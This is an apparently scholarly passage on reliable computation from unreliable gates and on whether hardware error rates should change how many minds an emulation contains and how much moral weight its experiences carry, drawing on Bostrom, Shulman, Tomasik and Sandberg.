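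Exact limits followed for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the limit for all gates with three inputs, so no cleverer gate does better than a majority vote. For NAND gates with two inputs, the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, according to Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, extended that figure to all gates with two inputs. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the limit for any odd number of inputs k:

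½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C), where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1.

The highest error rate that two-valued components can tolerate is 1/6 for gates with three inputs, 23% for five and 44% for 101. Components with more than two values can tolerate higher rates. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, showed that three-valued components with enough inputs per gate allow reliable computation at any error rate below two thirds, if the two wrong values are equally likely.

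These limits depend on assumptions that real hardware may not meet. All gates must fail independently, and Hajek and Weller point out that their gates are "reliably unreliable", failing with a probability of exactly ε. If we know only that the error rate is at most ε, their limit for three-input gates lies between 8.4% and 1/6. Unger conjectures that the limit for two-input gates also holds for circuits in general. Voting does not correct a design fault that all the copies share.

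### Which level counts

A multiplexed machine with bundles of 20,000 lines therefore makes about 300 gate errors in every encoded operation, and gets the operation wrong less than once in 10¹⁸ times. (Here and below, applying the four views to such machines is this report's extension of them.)

Chalmers's definition favours counting errors at the encoded level, because it requires only that *some* division into components and *some* mapping make all the rules true. We can treat each bundle as a component, since it has its own physical region, and map "at least 93% on" to 1 and "at most 7% on" to 0. The machine then follows its rules almost without exception. This also eases the earlier problem that any threshold for whole states would exclude nearly every large machine. If a million bundles each carry out one operation per step, the whole next state is wrong less than once in 10¹² steps.

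The limit of 1/6 and the other limits concern which parts could make up a reliable machine. Although they aren't arbitrary, none of them can serve as the missing figure for "reliable enough". Gates with ε = 0.005 are within every one of these limits, yet a machine built from them without redundancy makes its first error after about 200 gate operations.

Someone who thinks that only the actual run matters must decide what to record as the trace. If we list every gate's output, the multiplexed machine never produces the target trace, and no two of its runs are alike. If we list only the value of each bundle, practically every run produces the target trace, and not by luck. Anyone who relies on the trace alone needs some reason to allow one grouping of physical states and not another. Here the run itself gives a reason to group by bundle, because gates go wrong all the time during the run and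 the bundles recover.

A multiplexed machine is less of a problem than a lucky run for the view that the parts must have worked as they were built to. On a lucky run, broken gates give the right outputs by accident, whereas the gates that fail in a multiplexed machine mostly give wrong outputs and the right result comes from those that worked. Voting can also hide permanent faults. If we triplicate the two-bit counter and vote on its stored bits at every step, and one copy has the AND gate that wrongly carries on "hold", the other two copies outvote it and the encoded counter obeys all eight rules. Barnes's requirement of an active cause is harder to apply. When three copies agree, changing any one of them would not change the vote, so we have to say that they cause the result jointly.

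The choice of level matters most if experience comes in fractions. Bostrom ties the quantity of experience to how deterministic the components are, and his examples have no error correction. If the components are gates with ε = 0.005, a multiplexed machine, despite its extra gates, has the same quantity of experience as a plain machine that happens to run without errors. That quantity is perhaps 0.99 if we use the gates' dependence as the measure. If the components are bundles, the multiplexed machine has a whole mind, to within a few parts in 10¹⁸, and ordinary error-corrected computers lose almost nothing.

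The best argument for the encoded level is that a gate is itself a kind of bundle. Its output depends on very many electrons, whose individual movements are very noisy, and it is reliable only because the noise averages out. Von Neumann compared his restoring layers with amplification in electrical circuits, where some vacuum tubes perform the logic and others restore the signal's strength. If errors always counted at the lowest level, hardly any machine would run a program, yet Bostrom assumes that real computers do.

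That does not mean we can always count errors at whichever level has the fewest. Someone could run an unprotected machine on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and accept the answer that came up at least twice. That answer would be more reliable, but Monday's run would still contain just as many errors. It seems to matter that the correction happens during the run, before an error can affect later steps. Tan and colleagues' account of encoded values fits this. Repeated correction has certain stable outcomes, and all the states that correction moves towards the same outcome count as one value. So the machine's own behaviour determines which physical states count as 0s and which as 1s, unlike the contrived mappings that can match any network to any algorithm. Someone who ties consciousness to the hardware's causal structure, as integrated information theory does, can still reply that 300 gate errors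 per operation make a difference to the experience.

### Three copies and the number of minds

According to Gács (1986), reliable computation with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. An emulation on poor hardware would therefore contain many copies of every bit. If three separate computers running the same mind have three experiences, as Duplication implies, we need to know whether three copies that keep voting to correct errors also have three.

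Bostrom's point about split gates whose outputs immediately rejoin suggests that redundant copies don't create additional minds. The two halves of such a gate cannot act independently, and only individual operations are duplicated. Much the same is true of copies that vote after every operation. Even if three lines continue after each vote, a copy that strays is outvoted at the next step, so none can run independently. On this reasoning there is one mind, whether the machine has three copies of each bit or 20,000.

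Suppose instead that the copies vote once an hour. An hour is easily long enough, relative to the computer's clock speed, for Bostrom to count the copies as separate. He reasons similarly about two halves of a computer joined by devices randomly set to pass or block signals. If the settings change only a few times during a run, he looks at which parts were in fact insulated and for how long. Each copy would produce an hour of experience on its own, so there should be three minds between votes. If one copy of an emulated person has diverged from the other two by the end of the hour, the vote overwrites her memories with theirs.

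The lower the error rate ε, the less often the copies need to vote. As an illustration, consider the amount by which a bit's chance of being correct exceeds one half. Each stage between votes multiplies this margin by 1 − 2ε, and a vote can multiply it by at most 1.5. The bit therefore survives only if (1 − 2ε)ᵐ is more than 2/3, where m is the number of stages from one vote to the next, including the vote. At ε = 0.01, the copies must vote at least every 20 stages. At a billion stages a second, they can wait about 200 million stages, or a fifth of a second, if ε = 10⁻⁹, and more than two days if ε = 10⁻¹⁵. In a real program, errors spread from one bit to others, so the copies would have to vote more often.

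On very bad hardware, then, the copies must vote too often to become separate minds, while on good hardware they can run independently for long enough to become three. The count is less clear for hardware in between. If the copies vote every half second, the experience of a flash of light might exist three times, but a ten-second melody spans 20 votes, so the experience of hearing it may not.

Engineers could also replace the votes with a comparator, which reads all three copies at every step and intervenes only when they disagree. If the copies never disagree during a run, the comparator sends nothing back, and they do exactly what three separate computers would do. By Bostrom's reasoning there is still only one mind, because the comparator would have corrected any copy that diverged from the other two. If only the actual run matters, there are three minds, because a device that never intervened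 cannot have merged the copies into one.

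## Whether error rates should discount moral weight

If a machine runs three copies of an emulation that keep voting on their results, and those copies contain three minds rather than one, a toothache on that machine is three times as bad. Similarly, if an unreliable machine produces only 0.85 of an experience, its pains may have only 0.85 of the usual moral weight, which is how much a being's welfare counts in ethical comparisons.

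Very little published work deals with whether error rates should discount moral weight. Bostrom says only that people might one day build systems whose fractional number of minds matters ethically. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) lists "implementation robustness" among the respects in which the quantity of experience may be a matter of degree, along with the number of copies, the number of repetitions and the duration. It briefly explains that a more robust system is a less ambiguous case of a particular computation, but gives no formula. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) describes nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources, such as easier copying and faster thinking, but reliable hardware is not one of them. Except where a source is named, the formula, policies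 and calculations below are illustrations and do not come from the literature.

### Chance, doubt and quantity

Someone might give a faulty machine less moral weight because it will probably go wrong, because they doubt that it has a mind at all, or because they think it produces less than a whole experience. The size of the discount has to be estimated separately for each reason.

- r is the chance that a run matches the target computation. It depends on the hardware and the length of the run, and once the run is over we no longer need it.
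- c is our credence, or degree of confidence, that the target computation would produce a mind on perfect hardware. It changes as we learn more about consciousness.
- q is the quantity of experience that the machine produces. If Bostrom is right, q can be below 1 even on a run that has already succeeded, and learning more about consciousness would not raise it.

Let V be the welfare of a whole mind on the target run, and V′ its average welfare on runs that depart from the target. Then

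expected value = c × q × [r × V + (1 − r) × V′].

The quantity q applies to both kinds of run because Bostrom makes it depend on how deterministic the components are, and the components are the same however the run turns out.

Suppose an emulation is about to spend a minute in pain, with a welfare of −100 if everything runs as intended. We are 50% confident that such an emulation has a mind. The hardware has a 40% chance of matching the target for the whole minute, the quantity of experience is 0.9, and welfare averages −90 in minutes that go off target. The table gives the expected value and three incorrect ways to calculate it.

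| Mistake | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.9 × (−40 − 54) | −42.3 |
| Lowering the credence to 0.45 because the hardware is unreliable, then multiplying by the quantity as well | 0.45 × 0.9 × (−40 − 54) | −38.1 |
| Treating every run that departs from the target as empty | 0.5 × 0.9 × (−40) | −18 |
| Treating those runs as empty and also using the chance of success as the quantity | 0.5 × 0.4 × (−40) | −8 |

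In the last row, the same 40% counts twice, as the chance that the run goes well and as the amount of experience if it does. The result is less than a fifth of the correct figure. Once the minute is over and we know the run matched its target, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 × −100 = −45, and multiplying by 0.4 would be a mistake.

Doubts about how unreliable hardware affects experience should change only q. Someone might give 20% credence to a threshold view on which this machine is too unreliable to have any experience, 50% to Bostrom's view, which gives a quantity of 0.9, and 30% to the view that only the actual run matters, which gives a quantity of 1. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.75, so they should use 0.75 for q and leave c unchanged.

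If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, a chance of experience may instead be a quantity of experience. Under this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens on some branch of the universe, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that there may be more experience on a branch with a higher "measure", or weight. If quantum events cause a machine's errors, a successful run that would otherwise have a 40% chance is certain to occur, on branches with 40% of the measure. The 40% is then an amount of experience, not a chance, but it still enters the calculation only once.

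### Four policies

Even if a run has matched its target computation, and we are sure that this computation produces a mind, we still have to decide how much an experience of quantity q should count.

We could multiply its welfare by q. The best argument for this proportional discount assumes that only the total amount of an experience matters and that the contributions of separate machines add up. Two machines that each produce half a unit are then worth as much as one that produces a whole unit, so each must be worth half as much. The same reasoning works for any other fraction. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks that twice as much pain is twice as bad, needs a reason not to apply the same reasoning to fractions.

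A threshold policy gives full weight to every mind above some quantity and none to those below it. The best argument for it is equality, since an emulated person's claims would not shrink because her employer had bought cheaper chips. On the related question of moral status, Shulman and Bostrom report that some philosophers think humans have a "full moral status" that nothing can exceed, while Shelly Kagan thinks that status comes in degrees and that a being's interests should count in proportion. A threshold is also easier to defend in a policy than in a theory of what has a mind, because a policy's threshold can be an open convention, like a voting age of 18. But operators could exploit a convention about suffering. With a threshold of 0.5, an operator could run a million tormented emulations at 0.49 and do nothing wrong under the policy.

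A principle in Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* gives two versions of your brain equal moral weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. Someone who rejects any discount can argue from this that an emulated person's pain counts fully on a successful run, because she cannot tell whether her gates are reliable. However, Tomasik pointed out that the word "you" in this principle already assumes an answer about how many of you there are, and later called the principle slightly inadequate. Bostrom could also say that the principle compares whole minds, and that the person on the unreliable machine is not quite a whole mind.

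Tomasik is sympathetic to caring about a physical process in proportion to how naturally we can interpret it as the algorithm that matters to us. This would discount strained interpretations, but it isn't directly connected to how often parts fail. He also thinks that "Boltzmann brains", minds that form briefly by chance, matter ethically, although they are probably extremely rare. A computation that runs correctly by luck on unreliable hardware is somewhat similar, so he would presumably give it some weight.

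Under the last policy, we weight a machine by our credence that it has a mind, and we treat any mind it has as a whole one. The best argument for this policy is that we have to act on uncertain beliefs about consciousness anyway, and it requires nothing more. We do not have to choose among the measures of faulty implementation, which give very different numbers for the same gate.

Weighting by credence can look just like a proportional discount. Suppose that each of 100 emulations of the same design gets a weight of 0.85. If 0.85 is a quantity, together they are worth 85 minds. If it is a credence, there is an 85% chance that all 100 are minds and a 15% chance that none are. The expected value is the same, but someone especially worried about the worst case would treat the two cases differently. Research is also worth funding only in the second case, because an experiment or a better theory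 might move the credence to 0 or 1.

For hardware good enough to run a mind without error correction, a proportional discount makes almost no difference. If we measure quantity by dependence, the discount is about one part in 70 trillion at the error rate that gives an emulated mouse an even chance of an error-free second. To halve the quantity, gates would have to err a quarter of the time. Without error correction, a machine made of such gates would match its target for 1,000 operations about once in 10¹²⁵ runs. In practice, then, a successful run would produce half a mind only on a machine that corrects its errors, and only if errors in individual gates count toward the discount.

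### Making the hardware worse

Thought experiments can still test the proportional policy. Suppose an emulated woman has a severe toothache. Her operator cannot treat it, so he makes her gates less reliable instead, and by luck no errors occur. She groans as before, asks for help in the same words and later remembers the same pain. But if the quantity of her pain has fallen from 1 to 0.3, the proportional policy counts this as an improvement, as good as curing seven out of ten people with the same toothache.

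Bostrom answers the objection that nothing has got better for her by saying that there is less pain, just as there is when one person suffers instead of two. This answer is stronger than it first appears. If a dentist cures seven of ten people with toothaches, the other three feel no relief, but the dentist has still achieved something. So a reduction in pain can be good even if someone still in pain doesn't notice it.

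The dentist helped seven people, but it is hard to say whom the operator has helped. Bostrom suggests that if we want to talk about subjects of experience, we should perhaps say that they come in fractions too, in which case the operator would have spared seven-tenths of a sufferer. Someone who cares only about the total amount of suffering can accept this. Someone who thinks that pain is bad because of the complaint it gives the person who feels it will say that the woman's complaint is just as strong as before. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists as open the general question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are.

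Suppose the woman must choose for herself between one hour of pain at quantity 1 and two hours of the same pain at quantity 0.4. The proportional policy favours the two hours, since 2 × 0.4 is 0.8, which is less than 1. She would surely choose the one hour, because she would experience the alternative as twice as long.

This does not refute the policy, since the same conflict arises with whole minds. A copy would rather be one of three that each suffer one hour of pain than a single copy that suffers two, although the three suffer more in total. Her choice does show that the quantity of pain is a poor guide to self-interest. An operator who told her he was degrading her hardware for her own good would be wrong, even if Bostrom's account is correct and the world contains less pain as a result.

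The operator would not be this lucky on a real machine. By the same measure of dependence, lowering the quantity to 0.3 requires an error rate of 35%, which would scramble the woman's mind almost at once. Her pain might well stop, but only because she would no longer exist.

### Better machines and extra minds

If degrading hardware reduces the quantity of a mind, improving it must increase that quantity. Suppose that engineers upgrade ten happy emulations from a quantity of 0.9 each to 1. On the proportional policy, this is exactly as good as creating an eleventh, equally happy emulation on sound hardware, even though none of the ten notices any difference.

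Many people think improving existing lives matters more than creating new ones. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." It is unclear which of these an upgrade does, because it goes to people who already exist but gives them nothing they can feel, and on Bostrom's account it resembles creating part of another person. Someone who accepts the slogan should pay for upgrades if they count as benefits to existing people, but has no reason to if they count as new experience. The slogan was not written for fractional cases and does not settle how to classify them.

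Suppose a fixed budget buys either ten perfectly reliable machines or 100 cheap ones with a quantity of 0.85 each. The proportional policy counts the first option as 10 minds' worth of welfare and the second as 85, so it favours the cheap machines if their minds are happy and opposes them if their minds are miserable. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar question about the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, the most welfare comes from huge numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. Under a proportional discount, the best level of reliability would likewise depend on how the cost of each improvement in quantity compares with the welfare it adds, and it would rarely be perfect.

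### Do two half-minds make one?

Two identical machines, each with a quantity of 0.5 and each on a successful run, show the differences between the policies most clearly.

| Policy | Whole minds' worth of welfare |
|---|---|
| Proportional discount | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.4 | 2 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 0 |
| No discount | 2 |
| Credence only, at 50% | Either 2 or 0, and 1 on average |

Under the proportional policy, the pain of two half-minds is as bad as the same pain in one whole mind. This is fairly natural when the two experiences are identical, because Bostrom counts them as amounts of one kind of experience. It is less natural when the lives differ, as when one half-mind is an emulated pianist and the other an emulated gardener. Together they may count as one life, but they are still two people with their own friends and plans, and someone could break a promise to each of them.

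One possible solution is for quantity to reduce the weight of a person's welfare but not everything else we owe them. Shulman and Bostrom note that moral status might multiply the weight of interests or create a distinct set of duties. If it creates duties, the pianist could have a complete right not to be deceived even if her headaches count for half. Two half-minds would then count as one when we add up pleasures and pains, but each could still have full rights. This seems the most sensible version of the proportional policy, although it gives up the claim that half a mind matters half as much in every respect.

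The sum also assumes that a single number describes each machine, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that one always can. For a case between no subject and one subject, they suggest that a set of possibilities or a range might be better, since an exact number could imply more precision than there is. If we can say only that each machine lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the total for two machines lies somewhere between 0 and 2, which is almost no help in deciding what to do.

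They also describe an AI system that consists of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet. It might be one subject, 201 subjects or something in between, depending on how closely its parts are connected. They warn that calling an in-between case 101 subjects would risk treating it too much like 101 ordinary people. The same caution applies to calling two half-minds one person.

### Totals and averages

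Theories of population ethics rank outcomes with different numbers of people in them. A total view adds up everyone's welfare, so it can easily handle fractional minds by multiplying each mind's welfare by its quantity. An average view divides that total by the number of people, so with fractional minds we have to decide whether to divide by the total quantity of minds or by the number of machines that have one.

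In this example, nine whole minds each have a welfare of 10, and one emulation has a welfare of −10. The table shows what happens as the emulation's hardware gets worse but her run still matches the target.

| Quantity of the suffering emulation | Total welfare | Average, dividing by quantity | Average, dividing by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 8.95 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 9.78 | 8.9 |
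| Almost 0 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing by the number of machines makes the average jump at the bottom of the table. An emulation with almost no experience still counts as one of ten and pulls the average down to 9, but once she has no experience at all, the average rises to 10. Fractional minds were supposed to avoid such sharp changes, so dividing by the quantity of experience is more consistent for anyone who accepts fractions.

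But dividing by quantity also has an odd result. If everyone has the same welfare, making all the hardware worse by the same amount has no effect on the average. A world in which every emulation is in agony is as bad at a quantity of 0.1 as at 1. Bostrom's claim that quantity matters ethically then has little force, except when quantity changes the balance between lives that are going well and lives that are going badly. The view also implies that degrading the hardware of a moderately happy emulation would improve a world where others are happier, because her smaller share would raise the average.

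The total view has a different problem. It implies that a million billion emulations with wonderful lives at a quantity of 0.01 are worth 1,000 times as much as ten billion people with equally wonderful lives on sound hardware. This resembles Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Here, though, every life is excellent from the inside but exists only to a small degree. People who reject Parfit's vast population because its members have so little to enjoy cannot object to this one for the same reason.

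Some people think we have strong reasons to avoid creating lives not worth living but no reason to create happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss this asymmetric view. Combined with a proportional discount, it implies that upgrading a happy emulation's hardware may be worth nothing, while degrading a miserable emulation's hardware is still an improvement. Operators would then have a reason to run miserable emulations on the worst hardware that can still support them, even though the obvious thing to do is stop making them miserable.

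### When the run departs from the target

All these thought experiments rely on lucky runs. Typical runs on unreliable hardware depart from the target, and their value (V′ in the formula) usually matters far more than any fraction.

Small departures may not matter at all if, as Chalmers argues, a simulation may differ from a brain by as much as the brain's own noise would allow. You do not become a fraction of a person when a random fluctuation makes one of your neurons fire a millisecond late. An emulation in which a hardware error has the same effect seems to be in the same position. Its run departs from the target, but V′ is practically equal to V.

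Larger errors may change what the emulated person feels. In the standard format computers use to store decimal numbers, flipping one particular bit turns 1 into infinity, and flipping another turns it into −1. If an emulation stored pleasure as a single positive number, one error could in principle turn a pleasure into a pain. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a flipped bit could give someone infinite pleasure. Tomasik doubts it, because feeling pleasure probably requires a good deal of further processing, which he calls "hedonic work", though he admits this is speculative. If he is right, we should judge an error more by how the rest of the emulation responds to it than by the stored number.

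In these cases a discount for errors would be perverse. Suppose that a faulty memory cell holds an emulated man's pain signal at its maximum for a week. If we discounted his welfare because his hardware was faulty, his pain would count for less because of the fault that caused it. We should give him full weight and judge his welfare to be terrible. If so many errors pile up that no memory or coherent thought is left, V′ may be zero because nobody is there, and again we don't need a discount.

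A damaged emulation is more like an injured person than a fraction of a person. According to an article reposted by MacSurfer, "damaged or disabled emulations" are among the ethical issues that Anders Sandberg has considered. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Extending this principle to faulty hardware would mean comparing an emulated mouse whose circuits have failed with a living mouse whose brain is injured. The injury may change how much pain the mouse can feel, but we don't usually think that it makes a given pain matter less.

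A being's moral status could even be higher because of what it might have been. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of, but they mention a possible exception based on Kagan's work. Kagan thinks a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced her could easily have produced someone with typical human abilities. If this applied to emulations, one badly damaged by a few unlucky errors would have a higher status than its present abilities alone would give it, because it could easily have been undamaged.

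Judging the welfare of a damaged emulation would be difficult, because a fault might affect both her feelings and what she says about them, so that she reports being fine when she isn't. The Global Priorities Institute notes that researchers have not solved the problem of comparing people's welfare from what they say, and asks how far methods for comparing different animals would work for minds on inorganic hardware. Unlike doctors, engineers could restart the emulation from a backup on sound hardware, give it the same inputs and see what the fault had changed. But if the inputs were painful, repeating them would cause more pain.

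Engineers could also correct errors by restoring an emulation from backup. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that emulations can have "partial deaths", as when one is destroyed and then restored without her memories since the last backup, and that these do not seem as bad as ordinary deaths. If off-target runs had no value, restoring an emulation after every error would do no harm. But if they contain a mind with full moral weight, each restoration erases something she has lived through. For example, restoring her every evening because of a harmless error that morning would take away a day of her memories each time.
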